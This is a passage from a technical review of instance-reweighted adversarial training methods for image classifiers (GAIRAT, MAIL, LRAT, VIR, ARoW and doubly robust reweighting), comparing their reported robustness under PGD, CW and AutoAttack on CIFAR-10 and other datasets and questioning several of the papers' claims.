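Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. In an appendix, they attributed the fall to around 40% under CW to a mismatch between training on PGD and testing on another attack. They regarded this as a common defect of defences without a mathematical guarantee, and left it for future work. In the conclusion, they conceded that GAIRAT "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". They argued that nobody should expect training on one attack to protect against every other, and suggested training on all known attacks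 if an efficient way could be found.

A mismatch between the training attack and CW doesn't explain GAIRAT's results, though the general warning about such mismatches is reasonable. Standard adversarial training uses the same PGD attack on the same cross-entropy loss and differs from GAIRAT in how it weights training examples, so the mismatch should harm both methods equally. In the later ResNet-18 tests, however, standard adversarial training kept between 51.6% and 51.8% accuracy under CW, while GAIRAT kept between 39.9% and 41.0%.

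Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported about 40% accuracy under CW for both methods, so this contrast did not show up in their results. GAIRAT appeared to improve on standard adversarial training against PGD and match it against CW. Their estimate for GAIRAT agrees well with the later measurements, but the one for standard adversarial training is nearly 12 points lower than the later figure. They don't give the settings of the CW attack or say which checkpoints they tested. If they attacked networks from late in training, robust overfitting could explain part of the difference.

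### GAIR-RST

The GAIRAT paper reports an AutoAttack result only for GAIR-RST. GAIR-RST was trained partly on CW examples, and its loss differs too much from GAIRAT's for the result to be good evidence about GAIRAT itself. The result is also weak evidence for GAIR-RST's own modified weighting, because GAIR-RST scored only 0.11 points higher than the unweighted network of Carmon and colleagues.

Even that lead may come from GAIR-RST's slightly smaller perturbation limit, which was 0.031 instead of 8/255. The difference is roughly a tenth of one brightness step on the 0 to 255 scale. The accuracy of Carmon's network fell from 89.69% on clean images to 59.53% at a limit of eight brightness steps, an average of 3.8 points per step. At that rate, the smaller limit alone would raise accuracy by about 0.36 points, more than three times GAIR-RST's lead. The rate near the limit may differ from the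 average, but with equal limits GAIR-RST would probably have been slightly behind.

The *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* code repository nevertheless describes GAIR-RST as the best publicly available robust WRN-28-10 model on both clean accuracy and robustness. In the accompanying table, GAIR-RST has a clean accuracy of 89.36%. Carmon's network, which the table marks as available, has a higher clean accuracy, and an available network by Wu and colleagues has a higher AutoAttack score, 60.04%. Neither beats GAIR-RST on both measures, so the claim could be true only for some combination of the two.

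The comparison with Carmon's network also bears on the argument that a defence must train on every kind of attack it is meant to resist. According to the GAIRAT paper, Carmon and colleagues generated their training examples with ten-step PGD on cross-entropy, so their network never trained on CW examples. It still did about as well as GAIR-RST under AutoAttack. Testing whether the weights contribute anything to GAIR-RST would require keeping the extra images and the CW examples while replacing the varying weight $\omega$ with a constant. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

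## MAIL: weighting images by probabilistic margin

Wang and colleagues showed that GAIRAT is weak under AutoAttack and attributed this to its geometry value $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps an image withstands before the network misclassifies it. Their replacement, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), sets the weights from the network's predicted probabilities instead. MAIL-AT, the version based on standard adversarial training, is much more robust than the unweighted method under PGD but slightly less robust under AutoAttack. MAIL-TRADES uses much gentler weights and improves on TRADES under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

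### The criticism of step counts

With a ten-step attack, $\kappa$ can take only eleven values, so images at very different distances from the boundary share the same value. Wang and colleagues compared $\kappa$ with the network's confidence on the clean images. Typical confidence hardly differed between images with a $\kappa$ of 7 and a $\kappa$ of 9, and confidence varied widely among images with the same $\kappa$.

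The count also depends on the path the attack takes. To show this, Wang and colleagues attacked one image with up to 50 steps of PGD. The loss stopped rising at about step 14 and the attack never succeeded, so $\kappa$ was 50 and the image counted as one of the most robust. When they added momentum to PGD and searched for the best step size at each step, the loss kept rising and the attack succeeded at step 15.

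The example shows that a high $\kappa$ can mean the attack got stuck, but it is only one image. The modified attack also took steps of 4/255 to 6/255, two to three times the usual size in training. GAIRAT normally counts only ten steps, and neither attack had fooled the network by then, so $\kappa$ would have been 10 with either attack. Using the better attack in training would not solve the problem, because its steps vary in length, so the step count is an even worse measure of distance.

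A third objection is that the top value of 10 covers both safe images and some that a better attack would break, and GAIRAT gives all of them almost no weight. Wang and colleagues found that the vulnerable images were a small share of this group on CIFAR-10, but argued that neglecting them causes GAIRAT's accuracy to fall under the CW attack. They did not test this directly, for example by restoring normal weights to those images alone.

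### Three probabilistic margins

MAIL replaces the count with a probabilistic margin, the probability of the true class minus that of the likeliest other class:

$$\mathrm{PM}(x, y) = p_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} p_j(x)$$

The margin is zero on the decision boundary and negative for misclassified images. Wang and colleagues define three versions:

- The clean margin is $\mathrm{PM}(x, y)$ for the original image.
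- The attacked margin is $\mathrm{PM}(\tilde{x}, y)$ for the image at the end of the PGD attack.
- The difference margin is $p_y(x) - p_y(x^{(\kappa)})$, the fall in the true class's probability over the first $\kappa$ steps of the attack.

They set the difference margin aside in the main experiments because its range is different and its meaning is similar to that of the clean margin. A more serious problem is that an image that resists the whole attack with almost no loss of confidence has a difference margin near zero, so it would get a large weight although it is among the safest. The difference margin also still depends on $\kappa$.

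By default, MAIL uses the attacked margin, as Zeng and colleagues did in the weighted minimax risk, but it turns the margin into weights differently and leaves the attack unweighted. Wang and colleagues call the margin path-independent, which is true in that it depends only on the final image, but a different attack can end at a different image. In their 50-step example, the attacked margin would be positive after ordinary PGD and negative after the modified version. The margin's advantage over $\kappa$ is that it can still show when an image that survived the attack ended up close to the boundary.

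A probabilistic margin also isn't a distance in image space, because rescaling the logits changes it without moving the boundary. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the true class first, the margin is 0.42, but dividing the logits by ten reduces it to 0.035 and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.9999. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, avoid this by dividing the difference between two logits by the size of its gradient with respect to the image. The result estimates the distance to the boundary and doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. They report that penalizing the logits' gradients further improved MAIL's robustness.

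Wang and colleagues preferred probabilities to raw logits because the typical gap between logits may differ from class to class. In an appendix, they compared the two in MAIL-TRADES and reported accuracy under AutoAttack of 50.60% with the probabilistic margin and 49.20% with the logit margin. They don't say whether they adjusted the weight formula for the wider range of the logits, so more extreme weights could explain part of the difference.

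### From margins to weights

The raw weight is a sigmoid function of the margin, with a slope $\gamma$ and a bias $\beta$:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}_i - \beta)}}$$

The weight is one half where the margin equals $\beta$, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the curve steeper. For each batch, MAIL runs a ten-step attack with a step size of 2/255, computes the margins and raw weights, and divides the weights by their average so they average one. It then updates the network with the weighted loss. Like GAIRAT, MAIL has a burn-in period, which lasts 74 epochs.

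MAIL-AT uses a slope of 10 and a bias of −0.5, while MAIL-TRADES uses a slope of 2 and a bias of 0. The commands in Wang and colleagues' released code use the same values. The table shows both settings applied to a hypothetical batch of 128 images, a quarter of which the attack has fooled. "Scaled" weights have been divided by their average.

| Attacked margin | Images | MAIL-AT, raw | MAIL-AT, scaled | MAIL-TRADES, raw | MAIL-TRADES, scaled |
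|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 0.993 | 6.31 | 0.881 | 2.13 |
| −0.5 | 24 | 0.5 | 3.17 | 0.731 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 32 | 0.0067 | 0.042 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.269 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.0000003 | 0.000002 | 0.119 | 0.29 |

In MAIL-AT, the 32 misclassified images carry 99% of the total weight, and the batch is equivalent to about 29 equally weighted images. In MAIL-TRADES, the same images carry 46% of the weight, and the batch is equivalent to about 94 equally weighted images.

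MAIL-AT's settings fit poorly with the idea of concentrating on images near the boundary, because an image exactly on the boundary gets about 1/150 of the weight of one that the network confidently misclassifies. Wang and colleagues argue, however, that misclassified images are the most critical and should get the largest weights. Mislabelled images can therefore keep large weights, as in GAIRAT, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels could harm MAIL more than standard adversarial training.

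The two versions also apply the weights to different losses. MAIL-AT multiplies the cross-entropy on the attacked images, which is its whole loss. MAIL-TRADES multiplies only the TRADES penalty:

$$-\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \lambda \, \omega_i \, \mathrm{KL}_i$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the penalty, $\omega_i$ is the scaled weight and $\lambda$ is 5. The first term is unweighted, so every clean image contributes fully to it. GAIR-TRADES instead weighted the first term and left the penalty unweighted. MAIL-AT and MAIL-TRADES differ in the severity of the weights, the loss and the training attack, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

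### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives averages over five runs from Wang and colleagues, in per cent. PGD uses 100 steps.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | APGD, cross-entropy | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard AT | 84.86 | 48.91 | 47.70 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| ResNet-18 | MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 53.20 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.37 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
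| ResNet-18 | MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.92 | 52.89 | 50.60 |
| WRN-32-10 | Standard AT | 87.80 | 49.43 | 49.12 | 53.38 | 48.46 |
| WRN-32-10 | MAIL-AT | 84.83 | 58.86 | 55.82 | 51.26 | 47.10 |
| WRN-32-10 | TRADES | 86.36 | 54.88 | 55.02 | 56.18 | 53.40 |
| WRN-32-10 | MAIL-TRADES | 84.00 | 57.40 | 56.96 | 56.20 | 53.90 |

MAIL-AT shows a milder version of GAIRAT's pattern. On ResNet-18 and WRN-32-10 respectively, its robust accuracy is 6.3 and 9.4 points higher than standard adversarial training's under PGD, but 2.7 and 2.1 points lower under CW and 0.7 and 1.4 points lower under AutoAttack. It still beats GAIRAT under AutoAttack, by 10.9 points on ResNet-18 and 6.8 on WRN-32-10. On WRN-32-10, its clean accuracy is also 3.0 points lower than standard adversarial training's.

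MAIL-TRADES beats TRADES under every attack. Under AutoAttack, the gain is 2.5 points on ResNet-18 but only 0.5 on WRN-32-10. On ResNet-18, the gain is larger under AutoAttack than under any of the three single attacks, so it must come mostly from images that TRADES misclassifies under the other attacks in AutoAttack.

Clean accuracy also falls by 2.2 to 2.4 points. Part of the gain may come from a larger total penalty. Images with small margins tend to have large penalties, so giving them more weight raises the total even though the weights average one. Increasing $\lambda$ in ordinary TRADES would have a similar effect. Comparing the two methods at equal clean accuracy would show how much the weights contribute, but Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

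On two other datasets, Wang and colleagues obtained the following results with a ResNet-18:

| Training | SVHN, clean | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 93.55 | 54.76 | 46.58 | 60.13 | 28.69 | 24.76 |
| MAIL-AT | 93.68 | 65.54 | 41.12 | 60.74 | 27.62 | 22.44 |
| TRADES | 93.65 | 55.12 | 45.74 | 60.73 | 29.83 | 24.90 |
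| MAIL-TRADES | 89.68 | 58.40 | 49.10 | 60.13 | 30.28 | 24.80 |

The reversal is much larger on SVHN, where MAIL-AT leads by 10.8 points under PGD but trails by 5.5 under AutoAttack. MAIL-TRADES gains 3.4 points over TRADES on SVHN but loses 4.0 points of clean accuracy, and it has no advantage under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100.

### The paper's claims

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that MAIL achieved the best or second-best robustness against all four attacks holds only if one counts MAIL-AT and MAIL-TRADES as a single method and takes the better result for each attack. The improvements they list for ResNet-18 come from MAIL-AT under PGD and APGD, and from MAIL-TRADES under CW and AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, MAIL-AT is less robust than the method without weights, so the abstract's claim that margin-based weighting outperforms its competitors does not hold in that case.

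Their practical advice to use MAIL-TRADES by default is sounder, because it matched or beat every unweighted method under all four attacks in their CIFAR-10 tests. They also attribute the difference between the two versions to the learning objective, which implies a better measure of closeness isn't enough.

A preprint of the paper uses different settings for MAIL-AT, with a slope of 30 and a bias of −0.07, which would give nearly full weight to an image with a margin of −0.5 and about 0.11 to one on the boundary. AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 was 44.10% in the preprint and 44.22% in the final version, which suggests that the exact shape of the weighting curve matters little. However, the WRN-32-10 results are identical in the two versions, so it is unclear which settings produced them.

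### How much of the weakness came from $\kappa$

Wang and colleagues also used $\kappa$ and the two main margins to weight the same three kinds of training. The table gives ResNet-18 accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and includes the unweighted results from the main comparison.

| Training | No weights | $\kappa$ | Clean margin | Attacked margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 44.90 | 36.32 | 44.25 | 44.10 |
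| MART | 48.40 | 46.00 | 46.70 | 47.20 |
| TRADES | 48.10 | 44.40 | 49.52 | 50.60 |

Both margins did better than $\kappa$ in every comparison, by 0.7 to 7.9 points, but only TRADES did better with weights than without them. MAIL-MART has the same gentle slope and bias as MAIL-TRADES, yet it scores 1.2 points lower than MART. It applies the weights to the terms that push attacked images towards their true class, so even gentle weights can do harm when applied to those terms.

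The comparison does not isolate the effect of the measure, because the weight formula changes too. For TRADES, so does the part of the loss that the weights multiply. Still, the large gain over $\kappa$ in standard adversarial training suggests that Wang and colleagues were right to look for another measure. MAIL-AT's remaining deficit makes it unlikely that the flaws of $\kappa$ explain the whole problem.

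Wang and colleagues also tested MAIL-TRADES with a step function in place of the sigmoid, so that each weight was either 0.2 or 0.8 before scaling. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 50.60% to 50.30%. Two values worked almost as well as a continuous scale, so the main defect of $\kappa$ is probably not that it takes only eleven values.

A hinge function, which gives some images a weight of exactly zero, did much worse, at 43.40%. As printed, its formula removes the images with small margins, which MAIL is supposed to emphasise. Unless the sign is a misprint, the result shows the harm of discarding vulnerable images, but the experiment didn't test discarding safe ones.

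The choice of training attack mattered far more for MAIL-AT than for MAIL-TRADES:

| Training attack | MAIL-AT, PGD | MAIL-AT, AutoAttack | MAIL-TRADES, PGD | MAIL-TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 55.25 | 44.22 | 54.84 | 49.90 |
| CW | 65.55 | 37.20 | 57.55 | 50.20 |
| PGD on the KL term | 51.34 | 32.10 | 53.68 | 50.60 |

Training MAIL-AT on CW examples raised its accuracy under PGD by 10.3 points but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.0 points. This counts against the GAIRAT paper's suggestion that training on more kinds of attack would fix such weaknesses, at least if CW examples replace the usual ones. Without an unweighted network trained in the same way, we can't tell how much of the 28-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy comes from the image weighting.

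### Later tests

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* includes MAIL-AT in its tables, but most of the CIFAR-10 results are not a replication, because the figures for PGD-100, CW and AutoAttack match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations. The CIFAR-100 figures are also identical. The wide network is a WRN-34-10 in the later paper and a WRN-32-10 in the original.

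The paper adds results for attacks that Wang and colleagues did not use. On the wide network, MAIL-AT was 2.4 points ahead of standard adversarial training under FGSM, which uses cross-entropy. It was 2.4 points behind under FMN and 1.8 behind under both black-box attacks, Square and SPSA. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 0.4 points ahead under PGD-20 and 0.5 behind under AutoAttack.

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, where they ran MAIL's official code as a baseline for their own weighting method. They tested MAIL on STL10 (photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs), and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in which some classes have far fewer training images than others.

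| Dataset | PGD-20, standard AT | PGD-20, MAIL | AutoAttack, standard AT | AutoAttack, MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.29 | 55.12 | 45.22 | 44.08 |
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 42.37 | 45.64 | 39.55 | 37.17 |
| SVHN | 57.82 | 65.56 | 46.27 | 41.38 |
| SVHN, imbalanced | 51.08 | 48.48 | 41.13 | 34.46 |
| STL10 | 36.28 | 38.20 | 32.58 | 32.86 |
| GTSRB | 59.65 | 55.96 | 57.83 | 53.44 |

The CIFAR-10 figures for MAIL-AT are close to the original ones, so they support both its lead under PGD and its small deficit under AutoAttack. MAIL trailed under AutoAttack on every dataset except STL10, where it led by 0.3 points. Its CIFAR-10 lead under PGD was largest on the three weakest classes, where accuracy rose from 28.35% to 37.30%. One would hope that weighting helps these classes, but Sow and colleagues measured them only with PGD. Neither of the later papers tested MAIL-TRADES, so the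 evidence for its advantage over TRADES comes from Wang and colleagues' own experiments.

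## Later weighting methods tested with AutoAttack

MAIL changed the measure of closeness to the decision boundary used to weight each image. Four other methods set a minimum weight for each image, or derived the weights from an error bound or a worst case. Their papers report AutoAttack results for the same training with and without weights. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, adding the weights to standard adversarial training changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack by between −1.0 and +0.4 points. Adding them to TRADES raised it by up to 2.7 points, though part of that gain probably came from a stronger penalty.

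### LRAT: weights that depend on the attack

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT) in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*. Two of them, Gang Niu and Bo Han, had also worked on GAIRAT. The group argued that an image is safe only relative to a particular attack. GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images weights below 0.2 because PGD did not easily fool the network on them, but another attack might. The 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same set as the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW, though the paper shows this only in plots and gives no figure for the overlap.

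LRAT therefore attacks each training image with both PGD on cross-entropy and the CW attack, and trains on both results, $\tilde{x}^P$ and $\tilde{x}^C$. The loss for one image is

$$\omega^P L(\tilde{x}^P, y) + \omega^C L(\tilde{x}^C, y) + \left[0.1 - \omega^P - \omega^C\right]_+ L(x, y)$$

$$\omega^P = 2\sqrt{1 - p_y(\tilde{x}^P)}, \qquad \omega^C = 2\sqrt{1 - \mathrm{PM}(\tilde{x}^C, y)}$$

PM is the probabilistic margin that MAIL also uses. The bracket equals zero if its content is negative. It keeps each image's total weight above a minimum by adding weight to the clean image when both weights are tiny, so training never skips an image entirely. Gao and colleagues also rescale the weights so that the average total per image is one.

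They describe the method as weighting the attacked versions of one image against each other, with no weighting between images. But the formula does weight images unequally, because the total weight varies from image to image. If only two classes have nonzero probability, an image whose true class has a probability of 0.1 under both attacks gets three times the total weight of one with 0.9. GAIRAT's weights still vary far more between images.

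The table compares LRAT with the matching unweighted training. The TRADES rows use the checkpoint from epoch 60.

| Dataset, network and training | PGD-20, no weights | PGD-20, LRAT | CW, no weights | CW, LRAT | AutoAttack, no weights | AutoAttack, LRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, AT | 51.16 | 53.01 | 49.74 | 50.49 | 48.57 | 48.60 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10, AT | 53.13 | 55.01 | 52.26 | 53.72 | 46.21 | 46.13 |
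| SVHN, ResNet-18, AT | 55.97 | 59.76 | 52.90 | 55.47 | 47.84 | 47.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 53.26 | 55.21 | 51.74 | 52.97 | 48.15 | 48.24 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10, TRADES | 55.11 | 57.68 | 54.19 | 55.12 | 52.14 | 52.17 |

LRAT improved accuracy by 0.8 to 3.8 points under both attacks it trained on, but the difference under AutoAttack was never more than 0.2 points. The AutoAttack figure for standard adversarial training on the wide network is suspiciously low, at 2.4 points below the figure for the much smaller ResNet-18. The spreads in the paper come from repeating the attacks with different random starts, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

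Gao and colleagues concede that the improvement under AutoAttack is minor. They give the same explanation as for GAIRAT's failure, that AutoAttack was not among the training attacks, and recommend training on several different attacks. This explanation is not very convincing. The targeted DLR attack in AutoAttack uses a rescaled form of the same logit margin as CW, so an improvement under CW should have carried over at least partly to AutoAttack.

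They also trained ResNet-18 networks with parts of the loss removed:

| Training examples | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| PGD only, weighted | 52.66 | 49.20 | 47.72 |
| CW only, weighted | 50.57 | 51.13 | 47.81 |
| PGD and CW, weighted | 53.52 | 50.71 | 47.80 |
| PGD and CW, weighted, with the floor | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |
| The same, with the floor on the PGD image | 53.33 | 50.60 | 48.90 |

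Without the floor, all three weighted versions, including the one that trained on both attacks, were about 0.8 points less accurate under AutoAttack than standard adversarial training. With the floor, they matched the unweighted accuracy or exceeded it by 0.3 points. The size of this effect is surprising because, in the two-class example before rescaling, the floor applies only if the true class has a probability of at least 0.9996 under both attacks, which should be rare in an adversarially trained network.

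The experiments do not include a network trained on both attacks with equal weights, so the gains under PGD and CW could come entirely from training on the second attack rather than from the weighting.

### VIR: a confidence score, a divergence and a floor

Olukorede Fakorede and colleagues proposed VIR (vulnerability-aware instance reweighting) in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*. They think GAIRAT and MAIL do badly under strong attacks because their weights leave the less vulnerable images with too little influence. They also object that MAIL's margin ignores how vulnerable the clean image was to begin with. Their weight is

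$$w = \alpha \, e^{-\gamma \, p_y(x)} \cdot \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x) \,\|\, p(\tilde{x})\right) + \beta$$

The exponential is large if the network has little confidence in the true class of the clean image. TRADES uses the KL divergence as a penalty, but here it is only part of the weight. The constant $\beta$ sets a minimum weight for every image.

VIR-AT multiplies the cross-entropy on the attacked image by this weight, and VIR-TRADES multiplies the TRADES penalty by it. Both methods set the weights to one for the first 75 epochs. VIR-AT uses $\alpha = 7$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = 0.007$, and VIR-TRADES uses $\alpha = 8$, $\gamma = 3$ and $\beta = 1.6$. Suppose two images both have a divergence of 0.3, but the first has a clean confidence of 0.1 and the second 0.9. VIR-AT gives them weights of 0.78 and 0.0073, so the first counts 107 times as much as the second. VIR-TRADES gives them weights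 of 3.38 and 1.76, so the first counts 1.9 times as much.

VIR-AT's weights don't average one, unlike those in GAIRAT and MAIL. When its burn-in period ends, the weight of a confidently classified image falls from 1 to less than 0.01. This shrinks the total loss, so it also acts like a cut in the learning rate.

The AutoAttack results are percentages averaged over four runs. The last row comes from a separate experiment with 20 million training images from a generative model.

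| Dataset and network | Standard AT | VIR-AT | TRADES | VIR-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.92 | 48.21 | 48.32 | 51.03 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.90 | 51.94 | 53.09 | 54.55 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.94 | 45.91 | 45.64 | 50.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.75 | 24.73 | 24.83 | 26.25 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06 | 18.42 | 16.81 | 18.68 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, generated images | 62.42 | 62.95 | 63.03 | 64.31 |

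Under AutoAttack, VIR-AT is about as robust as standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 without the generated images, it gains 0.3 points or less, which is within one standard deviation of the unweighted result. It therefore avoids the losses of GAIRAT and MAIL-AT, but almost all of its improvement under PGD-100, 4.8 points on ResNet-18 and 5.4 on the wide network, disappears under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by 0.5 and 1.0 points.

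### What each part of VIR contributes

Fakorede and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with only some parts of the VIR-AT weight:

| Weight | Clean | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard AT) | 84.12 | 51.58 | 51.75 | 47.92 |
| Confidence score only | 84.35 | 54.50 | 49.61 | 45.48 |
| Divergence only | 83.90 | 51.17 | 51.90 | 47.95 |
| Product of the two, no floor | 84.48 | 57.20 | 51.25 | 47.32 |
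| Product of the two, with floor | 84.59 | 56.42 | 52.18 | 48.21 |

Weighting by the confidence score alone produces the usual pattern, with accuracy 2.9 points higher than standard adversarial training under PGD-100 and 2.4 points lower under AutoAttack. Multiplying the score by the divergence raises AutoAttack accuracy by 1.8 points, and adding the floor raises it by another 0.9. Weighting by the divergence alone changes almost nothing.

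A researcher who tested only with PGD would have left out the floor $\beta$. As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 0.007 and then to 0.1, accuracy under PGD-100 falls from 57.20% to 56.42% and then 53.52%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 47.32% to 48.21% and then stays nearly level at 48.17%. Similarly, raising the scale $\alpha$ from 1 to 8 increases accuracy by 2.3 points under PGD-100 but lowers it by 0.2 points under AutoAttack.

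These experiments partly support the diagnosis, because guaranteeing every image some weight helps. But the minimum of 0.007 is only about a hundredth of the weight a vulnerable image can get, so VIR-AT can match standard adversarial training with very unequal weights.

VIR-TRADES has a larger and more consistent lead, but it also uses a stronger penalty. After the burn-in period, each image's weight is at least 1.6 and is multiplied by a common factor of 5, so the penalty multiplier is at least 8 for every image. The unweighted TRADES baselines use multipliers of 4 on ResNet-18 and 6 on WRN-34-10.

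Another experiment in the paper helps to separate the effect of the weights from that of the stronger penalty. With $\alpha$ reduced to 1, the weights are almost equal, differing by only 12% between the two images above with clean confidences of 0.1 and 0.9. This network reached 50.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.32% for TRADES and 51.03% for the full method. About two thirds of the gain on ResNet-18 therefore appeared with nearly equal weights, which suggests that it came from the stronger penalty. The remaining 0.95 points came at nearly the same clean accuracy, so the differences in weight may well explain them.

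The 4.4-point gain on SVHN came with a 2.9-point drop in accuracy on clean images. A TRADES baseline with a larger multiplier would have been a fairer comparison there too.

### ARoW: more regularisation for less robust images

Yang and colleagues, who put GAIRAT's high PGD scores down to gradient masking, gave the same explanation for MART's. Their own defence, ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation), starts from an upper bound on the robust error, the probability that some allowed perturbation fools the network. If $F(x)$ is the predicted class and $z(x)$ is a perturbed image that changes the prediction wherever this is possible, then

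$$\text{robust error} \le P\left(F(x) \ne y\right) + P\left(F(x) \ne F(z(x)) \text{ and } p_y(z(x)) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The first term is the error on clean images. The second counts images whose prediction changes and whose true class ends up with a probability below one half. With two classes, the bound equals the robust error.

Training needs smooth functions, so Yang and colleagues replace each part of the bound. Cross-entropy stands in for the clean error, the KL divergence for a change in the prediction, and $2(1 - p_y(\tilde{x}))$ for the condition on the true class. The result is

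$$\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{LS}}(x, y) + 2\lambda \left(1 - p_y(\tilde{x})\right) \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x) \,\|\, p(\tilde{x})\right)$$

LS is label smoothing, which here takes a fifth of the target probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all classes. The KL divergence is not an upper bound on a change in the prediction, so the final loss no longer bounds the robust error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the KL term to stay close to TRADES.

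The loss looks like MART's, but the weighting factor uses the true-class probability on the attacked image instead of the clean one, and the cross-entropy applies to the clean image. As written, the factor is not purely a weight, because the gradient also passes through it and training can lower the loss by raising the true-class probability under attack.

ARoW improves on TRADES under AutoAttack in all of the main comparisons, which average three runs:

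| Dataset and network | Clean, TRADES | Clean, ARoW | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, ARoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.41 | 82.53 | 49.63 | 51.33 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.86 | 87.65 | 54.31 | 55.15 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.23 | 62.38 | 29.07 | 30.42 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 91.62 | 92.79 | 51.06 | 51.93 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 91.92 | 92.26 | 88.19 | 88.54 |

The SVHN gain is uncertain because the standard error of the TRADES result is 0.93 points. The CIFAR-10 gains are better supported than those of VIR-TRADES, because a stronger penalty can't explain them on the wide network. With $\lambda = 3$ on that network, the multiplier on the KL term is at most 6, the value TRADES applies to every image, and it falls to 0.6 for an image with an attacked confidence of 0.9.

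Yang and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ on ResNet-18, so ARoW and TRADES can be compared at nearly equal clean accuracy, a comparison that was missing for MAIL-TRADES. With $\lambda = 5$, ARoW has nearly the same clean accuracy as TRADES and is 1.7 points more robust. With $\lambda = 2.5$, it is equally robust under AutoAttack and 2.9 points more accurate on clean images.

ARoW's advantage over TRADES depends more on averaging the network's parameters over the later epochs than on label smoothing. On the wide network, ARoW led by 0.7 points under AutoAttack when neither method used label smoothing and by 0.5 when both did. Without averaging, ARoW fell slightly behind, with 52.95% against 53.16% for TRADES, although it was still 2.1 points better on clean images. Yang and colleagues suggest, without testing it directly, that the changing weights make the averaged networks more diverse, which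 would make averaging more useful.

With 500,000 extra training images and a WRN-28-10, ARoW reached 60.91% accuracy under AutoAttack. A TRADES network with the same activation function and parameter averaging reached 60.57%. HAT, which uses no instance weights but adds a term to TRADES that discourages needlessly wide margins, reached 60.96%. Weighting gave only a small advantage at this higher level of robustness.

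To see which images benefited, Yang and colleagues sorted the test images into groups by the true-class probability that a network with standard adversarial training gave them under attack. Under ten-step PGD, the ARoW network was robust on 166 more images than the TRADES network, and only five of these were in the most robust group, which is consistent with the method's design. In a similar comparison with MART under AutoAttack, ARoW was robust on 136 more images in the second-weakest group but two fewer in the weakest. The images with the lowest probabilities may be too difficult for either method.

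CoW (confidence weighted regularisation), a variant that Yang and colleagues derived from a second bound, complicates the explanation. It multiplies the penalty by $p_y(x)$, the confidence on the clean image, so it regularises confidently classified images more, while MART regularises them less. On a WRN-34-10, CoW had 54.79% accuracy under APGD with the DLR loss, close to ARoW's 55.17% and well above MART's 51.87%.

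CoW and ARoW both give a large weight to an image that the network classifies confidently until an attack changes its prediction, so CoW isn't simply the reverse of ARoW. But CoW's success makes it doubtful that a method must give weak images more weight to do well. It also suggests that MART's poor result has much to do with the choice of images for its penalty or with its main loss, which also differs from CoW's.

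### Doubly robust reweighting

Sow and colleagues presented doubly robust reweighting at ICLR in May 2024. They argue that earlier methods set their weights by rules of thumb, which may improve one measure such as PGD accuracy without making the network more robust overall. They also want to address the uneven robustness that standard adversarial training produces. In an example they cite, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averages 49% but is 14% for the weakest class.

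Their derivation uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution of data within some range instead of the observed one. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on the attacked version of image $i$, with $M$ training images. The weights are the solution of

$$\max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \ell_i - r \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \log(M w_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i = 1$$

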